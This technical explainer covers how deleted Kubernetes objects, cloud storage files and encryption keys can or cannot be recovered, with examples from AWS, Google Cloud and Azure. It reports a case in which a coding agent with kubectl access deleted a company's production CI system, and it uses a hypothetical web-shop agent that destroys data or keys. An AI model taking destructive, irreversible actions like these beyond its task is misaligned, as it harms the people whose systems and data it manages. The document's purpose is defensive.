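Many teams keep their Kubernetes configuration in Git, a version control system, and use a tool such as Argo CD or Flux to make the cluster match it. If a change breaks the configuration, they can revert it. *How I took down prod*, by blendedlabs, describes a commit in June 2026 that accidentally removed the root of all the configuration files. Production came back about 90 seconds after the engineers restored the root. The quick recovery suggests that no disks had been deleted, because a revert re-creates Kubernetes objects but not the data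 on deleted disks.

InfluxData's *Deleting Production in a Few Easy Steps (and How to Fix It)* describes a case where a revert would have made things worse. A mistake in the database company's automation gave a new application the same name as an existing one, and a reviewer missed the one-digit difference. Argo CD replaced the old application with the new one, which deleted an entire production environment. The engineers began to revert the change but stopped almost immediately when they realised that Argo CD would build a new instance without customer data.

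Most of the disks survived because their volumes used the `Retain` policy. The engineers re-created the missing claims and other objects by hand, then brought the system's components back in order. One component, Zookeeper, lost its disks, presumably because they used a different policy, but it had an hourly backup. Another copy of the customers' data was in object storage, outside the cluster. Full service returned in just under six hours, and InfluxData lost no data. Afterwards the company set every volume to `Retain` and configured Argo CD never to delete its databases or the namespaces that contain them.

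Git often lacks the passwords too, since teams avoid storing them there in readable form. *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026), by the software company HelixML, describes how an engineer on a plane gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, `kubectl` access to a production cluster. The agent deleted the system that tests and builds the company's software. The engineer spent half the flight rebuilding it and had to ask colleagues to send the passwords by WhatsApp.

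A backup of etcd contains the passwords and every other object in the cluster but, as the technical blog Cloudingenium points out, not the data on the disks. The Kubernetes project's instructions for restoring a backup are to stop every API server, restore all the copies of etcd and start the servers again. This returns the whole cluster to the time of the backup, so teams whose namespaces were unaffected by the deletion also lose their recent changes. The restored volume objects will still refer to any disks that have been deleted. Customers of the large providers' managed Kubernetes services can't restore etcd this way because they have no direct access to it, according to the guide *Kubernetes etcd*.

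Velero, an open-source backup tool, is better suited to a single deleted namespace. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Cloud Platform Disaster Recovery Scenarios* says to find the latest backup, then run one restore command with the namespace's name. Velero can restore volumes as well as objects, as it did for InfluxData, but only if the backup included them.

| Source | Objects | Data on disks |
|---|---|---|
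| Configuration in Git | Those it describes, often without passwords | None |
| etcd backup | All, but only by rolling back the whole cluster | None |
| Velero backup | Those in the chosen namespace | Up to the last backup, if it included the volumes |
| Retained disk | Only the persistent volume | Everything up to the deletion |

A team with regular Velero backups and retained disks can recover nearly everything. It can restore the objects and passwords from the backup and the latest data from the disks.

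### Deleting a type of object

Deleting a namespace limits the damage to one part of the cluster, but deleting a custom resource definition can cause damage throughout it. These definitions add new types of object to Kubernetes. For example, a database add-on might define a type called `Database` and run a real database for each object of that type.

Kubernetes' *Use Custom Resources* explains that deleting a definition also deletes every object of its type, in every namespace. Re-creating the definition brings back the type but not its objects. Deleting the definition of `Database` could therefore shut down every database that the add-on runs, and which disks survive would again depend on the reclaim policies. An agent might do this by removing and reinstalling a faulty add-on to fix it, which is reasonable with most software.

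Volume snapshots are also custom objects. Deleting their definition would delete every snapshot request in the cluster, and probably the underlying snapshots whose deletion policy is `Delete`.

Some add-ons use custom objects to manage resources outside the cluster. A recovery tutorial by abd-ulbasit describes one such setup on AWS, in which deleting a namespace can also delete cloud databases and buckets if certain settings are in place. Restoring the namespace makes the add-on recreate them, but they are empty.

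### Forcing a stuck namespace to finish

A namespace sometimes stays in Terminating for hours, usually because an object inside it has a finalizer and the controller that should remove that finalizer has failed or no longer exists. A widely shared fix is to clear the namespace's own list of finalizers and send the result to the API server, which then removes the namespace immediately. Google Cloud includes these steps in its troubleshooting guide.

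Red Hat's *The hidden dangers of terminating namespaces* created a password object with a finalizer that no controller would ever remove, deleted the namespace and forced the deletion to finish. The namespace disappeared, but the password object stayed in etcd. When a second team created a namespace with the same name, the old object was inside it. The team could read the first team's password and couldn't create its own password object with the same name as the old one.

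Finalizers on individual objects are riskier to remove. A claim may be stuck in Terminating because a database is still using it. If an agent treats this as a fault and removes the finalizer, the claim disappears and the volume's reclaim policy takes effect, which by default deletes the disk. The Kubernetes project advises against removing finalizers by hand unless the person understands what each one is for and has done its cleanup some other way.

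It is better to start with the namespace's status, which in recent versions lists the types of object that remain and the finalizers holding them, so an agent can look for the broken controller and repair it. If the deletion itself was a mistake, any claims left in the stuck namespace still have their disks, and the engineer can switch the volumes to `Retain` before anyone clears the blockage.

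## When can files deleted from a storage bucket be recovered?

Many companies, like InfluxData, keep copies of important data in object storage, along with photos, invoices and logs. The three large providers' services, Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage, have default settings that differ in which deleted files a customer can recover.

### A write replaces the whole file

A bucket stores each file under a name, such as `invoices/2026/0147.pdf`. The slashes look like they separate folders but are usually just part of the name. A program can change one line of a file on a disk, but in a bucket it normally has to upload a complete new file under the same name, which replaces the old one.

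Without versioning or soft delete, overwriting a file destroys its old contents just as deleting it would. An overwrite is also harder to notice, because the file still opens instead of causing an error. Suppose the web shop's agent exports the customer list from the new, empty `shop-db` and saves it over last week's export. Last week's list is lost, although the agent never sent a delete request. On S3, overwriting a file requires only permission to upload, so a policy that forbids deletions wouldn't have prevented this.

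Durability figures cover losses from failures such as broken drives, not mistaken deletions. AWS designs S3 for 99.999999999% durability a year, which means a customer with ten million files can expect to lose one about every 10,000 years.

### Versioning on Amazon S3

Amazon S3 can keep the old version of a file when someone overwrites or deletes it. This setting, called versioning, applies to a whole bucket and is off by default, according to AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning*. A customer can suspend versioning after turning it on, but can't return the bucket to its original unversioned state.

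According to AWS's *How S3 Versioning works*, every file has a version ID, which is `null` if versioning was off when the file was uploaded. Once versioning is on, S3 gives each upload a unique ID that nobody can edit. The newest upload becomes the current version, which S3 returns when a request gives only the file's name. Older versions stay in the bucket, and a request can fetch one by including its ID.

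If a delete request specifies only the file, S3 adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the current version. Anyone who then requests the file gets a "404 Not Found" error, but all the earlier versions are still there. If the delete request also includes a version ID, S3 permanently deletes that version without adding a marker, and AWS cannot recover it.

To restore a file after a plain delete, the customer removes the delete marker, and the version beneath it becomes current again. AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* gives the command, `aws s3api delete-object` with the marker's version ID. The same command permanently deletes a version of the file if it is run with that version's ID, so an agent that copies the wrong ID could destroy the version it was trying to restore. Copying the old version back to the same file name is safer, because S3 treats the copy as a new upload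 and deletes nothing.

An agent can also wrongly conclude that a file is lost. Ordinary listings leave out files whose current version is a delete marker, and requesting one returns a 404 error much like the one for a file that never existed. AWS's *Working with delete markers* describes two ways to tell these cases apart. The error response includes the header `x-amz-delete-marker: true` if there is a marker, and a `ListObjectVersions` request lists all markers and versions. If neither the file nor a marker appears in that list, the deletion is permanent.

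Turning on versioning just before a risky cleanup may not protect the files. AWS recommends waiting 15 minutes after first enabling it before uploading or deleting anything, because the change takes time to reach the whole system.

### The same file with versioning on, off and suspended

Suspending versioning on an S3 bucket keeps the versions that already have IDs but stops protecting new uploads. Each new upload gets the ID `null` and overwrites any earlier `null` version of the same file, according to AWS's *Adding objects to versioning-suspended buckets*. A plain delete also removes the `null` version and leaves a delete marker in its place, according to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*.

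Suppose the web shop's agent uploads January's price list as `prices.pdf`, uploads February's list under the same name, sends a delete request that doesn't specify a version, and then sends one that does. The table shows what happens to the file after each request. If versioning is suspended, the result depends on when it was suspended.

| Request | Off | On | Suspended before the first upload | Suspended between the uploads |
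|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload January's list | Stored as `null` | Stored as version A | Stored as `null` | Stored as version A |
| Upload February's list | Replaces January's | Stored as version B; A remains | Replaces January's | Stored as `null`; A remains |
| Plain delete | February's list is gone | S3 adds a marker; A and B remain | February's list is gone; a marker remains | February's list is gone; a marker and A remain |
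| Delete naming a version | Nothing left to delete | Naming B destroys February's list; A remains | Naming `null` removes the marker | Naming A destroys January's list |
| Recoverable at the end | Nothing | January's list | Nothing | Nothing |

After the plain delete, the shop could have recovered both lists if versioning had stayed on, but only January's if versioning had been suspended between the uploads. An agent asked to reduce storage costs might suspend versioning because that deletes nothing. Anyone who checked would still find the old versions, but files uploaded after the suspension would have no more protection from deletion than files in an unversioned bucket.

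### Lifecycle rules

Each version is a full copy of the file, and AWS charges for all of them. Customers limit the cost with lifecycle rules, which make S3 delete files once they reach a certain age. For example, AWS suggests a rule that deletes old versions 30 days after they stop being current. Under that rule, someone who deletes a file by mistake has only 30 days to restore it, even with versioning on.

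According to AWS's *Expiring objects*, a rule that expires current versions has the same effect as a plain delete. It adds a marker if versioning is on and deletes the file permanently if versioning is off. A separate type of rule permanently deletes noncurrent versions, though it can keep up to 100 of the newest ones. Together, the two rules can hide a file and later erase it without anyone sending a delete request.

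An agent can delete a whole bucket's contents with one badly written lifecycle rule, because these rules also apply to existing files. Suppose the engineer asks for a rule that removes temporary exports after 30 days, and the agent doesn't limit it to the exports. S3 will queue every invoice and photo older than 30 days for deletion. If `shop-files` has no versioning, the deleted files can't be recovered.

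AWS notes that lifecycle rules still delete files even if the bucket policy, the set of permissions attached to a bucket, denies every action to everyone. An agent that can edit lifecycle rules could therefore erase files it isn't allowed to delete directly. To check a file that should be kept, an engineer can request its details, and S3 will include the expiry date in its response if a rule applies. The engineer can then correct the rule, although AWS says changes can take up to 15 minutes to take effect.

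### Soft delete on Google Cloud

By default, Google Cloud turns on soft delete for every new bucket and keeps deleted files, overwritten files and deleted buckets for seven days. During that time, users can only list or restore them. Nobody can purge them early, including an agent that has deleted the wrong files and tries to remove the retained copies too.

Turning soft delete off after deleting files doesn't prevent their recovery either, because each file keeps the recovery window that applied when it was deleted. But if an agent first turns soft delete off to save money, and deletes files more than about 30 seconds later, those files can't be restored.

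Google Cloud also offers versioning. When versioning and soft delete are both on, deleting a file turns its current version into an old one, and deleting that old version makes it soft-deleted. On S3, deleting a specific version is permanent, though a retention lock can prevent the deletion.

On Google Cloud, customers can't use soft delete to restore a bucket or its files if someone deletes the project that contains the bucket. Google Cloud recommends restricting who can delete projects or keeping backups of important data in a different project.

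Google Cloud charges for soft-deleted data, so some customers turn soft delete off. Instaclustr, which runs databases for its customers, announced that it had done so, explaining that they could already restore lost data from backups for seven days. Those backups cover data deleted from the database, but the buckets appear to hold the backups themselves, so a mistaken deletion there may now be permanent. An agent should check the bucket's setting before relying on Google's default.

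### Soft delete on Azure

Azure calls a file a blob and a bucket a container. These containers are unrelated to the ones Kubernetes runs, and each belongs to a storage account. Azure has separate soft delete settings for blobs and containers, and Microsoft recommends turning on both, along with versioning.

Blob soft delete keeps deleted files and normally also saves a hidden snapshot of a file before someone overwrites it. Microsoft lists several exceptions:

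- Deleting the whole container or storage account bypasses blob soft delete.
- Overwriting a file in the archive tier, Azure's cheapest storage for rarely used data, destroys the old contents.
- Virtual machines write to some older types of disk by changing small sections of a blob. Azure doesn't save what those sections held before.
- If someone uploads a different type of blob under the name of a soft-deleted one, Azure permanently deletes all the soft-deleted data under that name.
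- The snapshots made before an overwrite aren't available in accounts with a hierarchical namespace, which have real folders. Versioning isn't available there either.

Container soft delete restores a deleted container and everything in it. It can't restore a single file from a container that still exists, according to Microsoft's *Soft delete for containers*. Neither setting covers deletion of the storage account, so a customer who deletes one has to rely on the less certain account recovery described earlier.

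According to Microsoft, blob soft delete is on by default for accounts created in the web portal but off for those created with PowerShell or Azure's command-line tool. Container soft delete seems to follow the same pattern. Microsoft (2021) announced that the portal would turn it on for new accounts, and Cloudaware, which sells cloud management software, lists it as off for accounts created from the command line. Agents usually work from the command line, so the accounts they create are likely to lack both protections unless the agents are told to turn them on.

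If versioning is on, Azure's undelete operation restores a file's soft-deleted versions but doesn't make any of them current. The file still seems to be missing until someone copies an old version into its place, so an agent that runs undelete once and checks for the file may give up too early.

| | S3 versioning | Google Cloud soft delete | Azure blob soft delete | Azure container soft delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
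| On by default | No | Yes | Only for accounts created in the portal | Apparently only for accounts created in the portal |
| Restores a deleted file | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restores an overwritten file | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Restores a deleted bucket or container | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| After someone deletes an old version | It is gone | It is soft-deleted | It is soft-deleted | Not covered |

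With default settings, S3 gives deleted files the least protection of the three services. A single plain delete or overwrite by an agent is permanent there, while Google Cloud keeps the file for a week.

### Deleting the bucket itself

S3 blocks deletion of a bucket that still contains files, old versions of files, or delete markers. AWS can't restore a deleted bucket, according to its *Deleting a general purpose bucket*.

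Several tools get around the refusal to delete a non-empty bucket by emptying it first. If versioning has never been on, the command `aws s3 rb --force` deletes every file and then the bucket. In a versioned bucket, the command only hides the files behind delete markers, so the bucket deletion fails and the data survives. Terraform's `force_destroy` deletes the old versions too.

This failure may puzzle an agent, because a normal listing shows an empty bucket while S3 returns an error saying the bucket isn't empty. The obvious way to clear the error is to delete all the remaining versions, but those are the only copies of the files. Before deleting them, the agent should ask whether anyone still needs them.

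"Emptying" a bucket can also mean two things on AWS. The command `aws s3 rm --recursive` adds delete markers if versioning is on, as AWS's *Emptying a general purpose bucket* notes, so the customer can undo it. The web console's option to empty a bucket permanently deletes all versions, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site. An engineer who tells an agent to "empty the bucket" should therefore specify whether to delete all versions.

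Google Cloud's *Delete buckets* explains that `gcloud storage buckets delete` works only on an empty bucket, while `gcloud storage rm --recursive` deletes the bucket and everything in it. The customer can undo either command if soft delete was on. From the command line, the customer must first restore the bucket, which comes back empty, and then restore the files with a separate request. The web console has an option to restore both together, but the files may take an hour or more to start coming back.

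### When someone else takes the name

As with a deleted Azure storage account, a Google Cloud bucket can be restored only if its old name is free. Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted buckets* states that if the customer "or anyone else" has created a bucket with that name, the original can't be restored until the new one is deleted. An agent that re-creates a deleted bucket can free the name by deleting the replacement. If a stranger has taken the name, the customer may be unable to restore the original before the recovery window closes.

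The same rule applies to Azure containers. Microsoft's *Delete and restore a blob container with .NET* says a deleted container's name stays unavailable for at least 30 seconds. That is too short to protect against an agent that keeps retrying until it has a working container.

A deleted S3 bucket cannot be restored. By default, all S3 customers share one set of bucket names, so anyone can take the name of a deleted bucket. Programs that still use the old name will send their requests to whoever registers it next. If the web shop's agent deleted `shop-files`, a stranger could create a bucket with that name and choose what shoppers see in place of the product photos.

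watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* shows how often programs keep using dead names. In November 2024, the security company began looking for references to abandoned S3 buckets, particularly in software from governments, large companies and major open-source projects. It registered about 150 of the names for little more than $400 and recorded what arrived. Over two months, the buckets received more than eight million requests, including some from government and military networks and from banks. Many of the requests were for software updates, programs or virtual machine images, so an attacker could have sent back malicious versions. The researchers chose buckets that looked interesting, so their results don't show how much traffic a typical deleted bucket receives. AWS later took over the 150 names to keep them out of attackers' hands.

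AWS therefore advises customers to empty an unwanted bucket but not delete it. Keeping the empty bucket costs little and reserves its name. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* also recommends that programs specify in each request which account should own the bucket, so that they don't reach one owned by another account.

Since March 2026, customers have also been able to reserve names, as announced in AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026). A reserved name ends with the customer's account number and region, and AWS rejects any attempt by another account to use it. Shared names remain the default, but administrators can set a policy that requires reserved names for new buckets. Existing buckets can't be renamed, according to AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*. To move `shop-files`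 to a reserved name, the engineer would have to create a new bucket, copy the files across and update every program that uses the old name. The engineer should then keep the old bucket, empty, in case a program still uses its name.

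## Why does destroying an encryption key make intact backups useless?

Versioning, soft delete and retained disks preserve the bytes of deleted data. Those bytes are normally encrypted, and a customer who controls the key can destroy it without changing the data. If the web shop's agent destroys `shop-key`, which is needed to decrypt all the shop's stored data, the files and backups will still appear in the shop's account, but nobody will be able to read them.

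### Envelope encryption

Cloud services rarely use a customer's key on the data itself. They use two keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key, D, encrypts the data. The customer-managed key, K, encrypts only the data key and normally stays inside the cloud provider's key service. If P is the readable data and Enc(key, input) means encrypting the input with that key, the service stores:

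- C = Enc(D, P), the encrypted data
- W = Enc(K, D), the encrypted data key, which engineers call the wrapped key

To read the data, the storage service sends W, the encrypted data key, to the key service, which decrypts it with K and returns the data key D. The storage service then uses D to decrypt the ciphertext C into the plaintext P. It keeps the unencrypted D only in memory, so the stored bytes alone are never enough to recover P.

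AWS creates one data key for each encrypted disk and stores the wrapped key with the disk. Cloud SQL divides a database into chunks and gives each chunk its own data key, according to Google Cloud's *About customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)*. Spanner, a larger Google database service, wraps its data keys with intermediate keys and wraps those with K, so all the data still depends on K.

This design makes replacing K quick, because the service re-encrypts only the small keys beneath it. Microsoft's *Azure SQL transparent data encryption with customer-managed key* states that this should take a few seconds in Azure SQL, a database service. But the design also means that terabytes of data can depend on a single 32-byte key.

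Nobody can recover such a key by guessing. The customer-managed keys that Google Cloud uses with its storage and database services are 256 bits long, so there are 2^256, or about 1.2 × 10^77, possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 3.7 × 10^51 years to try them all, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Guessing D instead is no easier if D is also 256 bits long, and it would unlock only one disk or chunk.

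### Copies that share a key

A snapshot contains C and W as they were at one moment, and a replica holds them in another place, but neither contains K. If K is gone, none of the copies can be read, so which key each copy depends on matters more than the number of copies.

Making a copy that doesn't depend on K requires K to be working, because the service must first decrypt the data. The service then encrypts the data again with a new data key, D′, and wraps D′ with a different customer-managed key, K′. The copy consists of C′ = Enc(D′, P) and W′ = Enc(K′, D′). Exporting a database to a bucket that uses another key makes this kind of copy. Downloading the data also produces a copy that doesn't depend on K, because the service decrypts the data for anyone with permission to read it.

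Some services encrypt certain copies with a different key, while others reuse the original's key unless the customer chooses otherwise. Google Cloud lets customers choose the key for an ordinary Spanner backup but always uses its own keys for scheduled incremental backups. According to AWS's *DynamoDB encryption at rest*, an on-demand backup of a DynamoDB database table stays encrypted with the key the table had when the customer made the backup. Copies made through AWS Backup, a separate service, can instead use the key of the vault that holds them, according to *Verification of DynamoDB cross-account backups to LAG Vault by encryption key type* from the consultancy Classmethod.

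| Copy | Key it depends on | Readable if the original's key is destroyed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud SQL backup or clone | The original's | No |
| Cloud SQL replica in the same region | The original's | No |
| Cloud SQL replica in another region | One from that region | Yes |
| Ordinary Spanner backup | The original's, by default | Only if the customer chose another key |
| Scheduled incremental Spanner backup | Google's own | Yes |
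| DynamoDB on-demand backup | The table's key at the time | Only if the table has changed keys since |
| DynamoDB copy in AWS Backup, with advanced features on | The vault's | Yes, if the vault has a different key |

After a DynamoDB table switches to a new encryption key, its existing backups still need the old one. An agent that then deletes the old key as a leftover will see no errors, because the table keeps working. The company will discover the loss only when it tries to restore one of those backups.

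### Failures that appear weeks later

AWS keeps a key "pending deletion" for a waiting period before deleting it, and the customer can cancel until that period ends. The key stops working almost at once, though. According to AWS's list of key states, a key pending deletion can't encrypt or decrypt anything. A disabled key can't either, but one request enables it again. A request to enable a key pending deletion fails until someone cancels the deletion. Cancelling leaves the key disabled, so an agent that still can't read its data afterward shouldn't conclude that it cancelled too late.

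Services that already hold D in memory keep running. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains this with an encrypted disk:

1. When a customer creates the disk, AWS generates a data key, wraps it with K and stores the wrapped key with the disk.
2. When the customer attaches the disk to a virtual machine, AWS uses K to decrypt the data key and keeps the result in the machine's encryption hardware.
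3. If K becomes unusable, the machine continues to read and write the disk, because that needs only the data key.
4. When someone detaches the disk, AWS removes the data key from the hardware. The next attempt to attach the disk fails.

Suppose the web shop's agent schedules `shop-key` for deletion on AWS. Photos and invoices probably stop loading within minutes, because the bucket needs the key service to decrypt files. AWS takes the database offline once it detects that the key is unavailable. Customer reviews, which are stored on the cluster's disk, still work. If the agent tries to clear the errors by replacing the machine, it would detach the disk and make the reviews unreadable too.

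The engineer should cancel the deletion. If the waiting period has already ended, the attached disk may hold the only data that is still readable. They should copy its files to storage that uses another key before anyone detaches the disk or stops the machine.

*Problems with auto unseal via Google KMS*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, describes a failure of this kind. The user ran Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and other secrets, and had it use a Google Cloud key to unlock its data at startup. An old version of that key had been destroyed. Vault kept working until it was restarted during maintenance, when it needed the destroyed version and couldn't start. According to the user, Google's support staff said the key had been gone for more than 24 hours and they couldn't restore it. This is one user's account, but it matches how these systems work.

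Google Cloud's terms for removing keys can mislead an agent. Each key has one or more versions, which hold the key material. Google Cloud's *Delete Cloud KMS resources* explains that "destroying" a version erases its key material after a delay, while "deleting" a version or key only removes it from lists. A customer can delete a version only after destroying it, unless the version failed to import or generate. The dangerous command is therefore `gcloud kms keys versions destroy`, rather than the one containing "delete". Removing a Google key through Terraform also destroys all its versions.

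### Finding out what depends on a key

AWS's key service does not record how much data a key has encrypted, and it stores none of that data. Until 2026, customers had to work out a key's use from AWS's request logs, which go back only 90 days unless the customer has arranged to keep them longer. That year AWS added a request called `GetKeyLastUsage`, which returns the date a key was last used to encrypt or decrypt data. In most regions AWS began tracking this on 23 April 2026, so an older key with no recorded use may have been used before then.

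A key's last-used date can also be misleading when production needs the key every day. AWS warns that a disk attached for months or years makes no requests to the key service, because the machine already has the data key. A snapshot that nobody has restored recently may show no activity either. AWS's announcement includes a script that lists every key unused for a chosen number of days. An agent asked to cut costs could run the script, find a key unused for 180 days and schedule it for deletion, even though the company's main disk depends on that key. AWS says to check for disks and snapshots that use a key before deleting it, however old its last use is.

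AWS also lets customers write a policy that blocks anyone from disabling or deleting a key used within a set period, such as the past year. This would protect the key of a busy database, but not the key of a disk that has stayed attached for longer than that.

Google Cloud's key usage tracking is more useful for this purpose because it lists the resources that a key protects, although only for services that support it. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* recommends checking that list, disabling the key version and then watching the logs for failures. If a process runs once a quarter, the version should stay disabled until that process has finished successfully. Google Cloud says that even these steps cannot guarantee that nobody needs the key.

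Replaced keys are particularly easy to mistake for unneeded ones. When a customer rotates a key on Google Cloud, new data uses the new version, but the service keeps the old versions active to read older data, according to Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation*. An agent might see two versions, one marked as primary, and destroy the other as obsolete. On Azure SQL, old backups still need the old key after a database's key is changed, so Microsoft tells customers to keep every key they have used for as long as they keep backups that need it.

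Microsoft describes a customer who switched an Azure SQL database from the customer's own encryption key back to one managed by Microsoft. The database ran without problems for more than two weeks, but became unavailable within minutes when the customer's security team revoked access to the old key. The documentation at the time did not advise keeping the old key, so an agent could have read it, waited two weeks as a precaution, and still caused the same outage.

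Asymmetric keys, which come in pairs, create a different problem. Anyone with the public key can encrypt data, but only the private key can decrypt it. AWS lets people download the public key and use it elsewhere, and those copies still work after the pair is deleted from AWS. Suppose the web shop gives its suppliers a public key for sending bank details. If the agent deletes the pair, the suppliers will get no warning and will keep sending messages that nobody can read, so the amount of lost data will keep growing. AWS's alarms can't detect this because the encryption happens outside AWS.

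### When a surviving copy of the key helps

Another copy of a destroyed key may still exist, but whether it can decrypt the old data depends on the provider and the type of key.

| Arrangement | What may survive | Can it decrypt the old data? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS multi-Region key, deleted in one region | Matching keys in other regions | Yes |
| AWS imported key, only the key material deleted | The customer's original | Yes, after importing it again |
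| AWS imported symmetric key, deleted completely | The customer's original | No |
| AWS imported asymmetric key, deleted completely | The customer's original | Yes, in a new AWS key or outside AWS |
| Google Cloud imported key, version destroyed | The customer's original | Yes, after importing it again |
| Key held by an outside key manager, cloud record destroyed | The outside key | Not on Google Cloud; AWS does not list it as an exception |
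| AWS key stored in the customer's own hardware modules | Key material in hardware backups | AWS does not list it as an exception |
| Azure key with a separate backup | The backup | Yes, after restoring it to a key vault |

AWS multi-Region keys are the most convenient protection. A primary key and its replicas in other regions can decrypt the same data. If an agent deletes a replica by mistake, an engineer can recreate it from the primary. AWS won't delete the primary until all its replicas are gone, and the primary's waiting period starts only then. But an agent that works through a list of "unused" keys region by region could still delete them all.

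Importing a key means generating it elsewhere and giving a copy to the cloud provider. On Google Cloud, keeping the original protects the customer if the cloud key is destroyed. On AWS, it doesn't if the key is an ordinary symmetric one, which uses the same secret to encrypt and decrypt. AWS ties data encrypted with a symmetric key to details unique to that key. A new AWS key made from identical material has different details, so it can't decrypt the old data. Asymmetric keys don't have this restriction because AWS uses standard formats for them.

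When an agent deletes the key material of an imported symmetric key on AWS, the deletion is reversible, but deleting the key itself is not.

Some companies keep their keys in an outside key manager, which the cloud provider contacts when it needs to use them. On AWS, deleting the cloud's record of such a key doesn't affect the outside key. Google Cloud also leaves the outside key intact if the customer manages it manually, but otherwise asks the outside manager to destroy it too. In either case, customers can no longer decrypt their data once Google has destroyed its own key version.

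The reverse mistake is hard to detect on AWS. If someone deletes the external key, the status of AWS's own key record doesn't change, but every attempt to encrypt or decrypt fails. An agent that checks only whether that status is "enabled" will miss the fault.

AWS customers can also store keys in a cluster of hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices built to hold them. When the waiting period for such a key ends, AWS tries to erase the key material from the cluster but does not remove it from the cluster's backups. AWS warns customers about this in case they want the key gone. A company that had lost data could ask AWS whether the backups would help, but it shouldn't rely on them.

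### Services that lock or delete data after losing the key

Some services give a customer only a limited time to restore a key. After that, they lock or delete the resource, even if the key still exists.

The limit is seven days for databases in Amazon RDS, AWS's main database service, and in Aurora, a related service, according to AWS's *How do I resolve an Amazon RDS instance or Aurora cluster*. It falls to two hours for RDS databases with read replicas, live copies that help answer queries. Google Cloud's rule for Bigtable, a database service for very large tables, is harsher. If a customer's action makes a key unavailable for more than 30 days in a row, Google Cloud deletes the data that depends on it, including backups, according to *Customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)*.

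| Service | Time without the key | What happens | If the key comes back later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SQL | 30 minutes | The database stays offline until someone reconnects it | It returns without many of its settings |
| Amazon RDS, with read replicas | 2 hours | AWS locks the database permanently | The customer can restore a backup to a new database |
| Amazon RDS and Aurora, otherwise | 7 days | AWS locks the database permanently | The customer can restore a backup to a new database |
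| DynamoDB replica in another region | 20 hours | The replica stops receiving and sending changes | The replica still exists, outside its group |
| DynamoDB table | 7 days | AWS backs up the table and archives it | The customer can restore that backup to a new table |
| Bigtable | More than 30 days | Google Cloud deletes the data and backups | Nothing is left to decrypt |
| Cloud SQL and Spanner | No limit given | The database goes offline | It returns automatically |

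AWS and Google Cloud both recommend disabling a key before deleting it, to see whether anything fails. This test is risky because some services limit how long a key can safely stay disabled. Disabling a key for an afternoon can permanently lock an RDS database that has read replicas. Google advises leaving a key disabled until a quarterly process has run, but this could lead to the deletion of a Bigtable database after a month if nobody notices the errors. An agent running this test needs to know every service that uses the key and finish before the shortest limit.

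DynamoDB's automatic backup doesn't help if the key is permanently lost, because restoring it requires the last key the table used. The backup does protect a company that disabled a key, forgot about it and enabled it again after ten days.

On Azure SQL, a database that loses its key for more than half an hour also loses its point-in-time restore history, its long-term backup policy and other settings. Someone then has to confirm the key again by hand, through the web portal or an API, according to a Microsoft recovery guide. The company needs to check its backup settings afterwards, because a database that appears healthy may no longer have the protection it had before.

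An agent trying to repair one of these databases may find that deletion is one of the few operations that still work. Azure SQL allows only deletion on an inaccessible database. While a key is disabled, Bigtable blocks creating clusters and restoring tables but still allows deleting tables and backups. AWS's instructions for a locked RDS database include commands that turn off deletion protection and delete the database without a final snapshot. If the agent runs those commands before restoring the data, AWS will by default also delete the automated backups that the restore may need.

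### The Azure SQL deletions of January 2019

Microsoft's Azure cloud once deleted some customers' SQL databases after a network failure cut them off from their encryption keys. BornCity's *Azure Active Directory outage & RCA for Azure Cloud hicups* (2019) reproduces Microsoft's explanation. On 29 January 2019, a faulty software update disrupted an outside company that ran domain name services, which translate server names into network addresses. Customers had trouble reaching parts of Microsoft's cloud for about three hours. The deleted databases used customers' own keys, and when they lost contact with Azure Key Vault, Azure mistakenly treated those keys as revoked.

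The Register's *Forget snowmageddon, it's dropageddon in Azure SQL world* reports that Microsoft told affected customers an automated process, meant to run when somebody removes a key, had inadvertently deleted their databases. Microsoft restored each database to a point less than five minutes before its deletion and asked customers to check whether the missing minutes of data affected anything outside the database, such as an order that a shop had already confirmed. It also waived several months of charges.

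Microsoft's policy was to delete databases after the loss of a key. It warned in its guidance at the time that if a key expired, Azure would delete the databases that used it within 24 hours. The software mistakenly treated an unresponsive key service as a sign that the customer had removed the key. Microsoft could restore the databases from backups because the keys still existed. If customers had destroyed the keys, those backups would have been unreadable.

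Azure SQL now makes a database inaccessible instead of deleting it. If the cause is a network fault, it waits 24 hours before cutting off access, and the database comes back automatically when the connection returns. If Bigtable and Spanner can't reach the key service, they try to keep working for up to an hour, then go offline until they can reach it again. Bigtable's 30-day rule covers only keys that a customer has made unavailable, for example by disabling them.

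An agent could easily repeat Microsoft's mistake in a cleanup script. If the script deletes any database whose key it can't find, a timeout or a missing permission could look the same as a destroyed key. The script should delete nothing unless the key service explicitly confirms that the key is destroyed.

### Crypto-shredding

Google Cloud's file storage uses cryptographic erasure, also called crypto-shredding. Companies use it to erase data they can't easily reach. Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton proposed it for backups in *A Revocable Backup System* (1996). At the time, a company that wanted to erase a file had to find every backup tape that contained it, and some tapes might be stored elsewhere. Boneh and Lipton's system encrypted files before writing them to tape. To erase a file from all the tapes, the system only had to destroy the file's key.

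In its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, revised in 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology accepts destroying the key as a way to clear storage devices. The main conditions are that the encryption is strong, the device never held the data unencrypted, and no usable copy of the key survives elsewhere.

Crypto-shredding suits the cloud because customers can't overwrite the provider's disks. Google Cloud suggests it for removing the data of a departing client or limiting the damage from a security breach. An accounting service, for example, could give each client a separate key. When a client leaves, the service destroys that client's key, which makes the client's records unreadable in the live database and every old backup without affecting other clients' records.

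Destroying a key fully erases the data only if no copies of the key survive, which is why AWS tells customers to delete old hardware-module backups. Microsoft warns that deleting an Azure key doesn't affect copies already restored to another vault. A provider that kept a spare key to rescue customers from mistakes could not promise them that their data was gone. Google Cloud may hold a destroyed key's material in its systems for up to 45 days, but customers can't recover it during that time.

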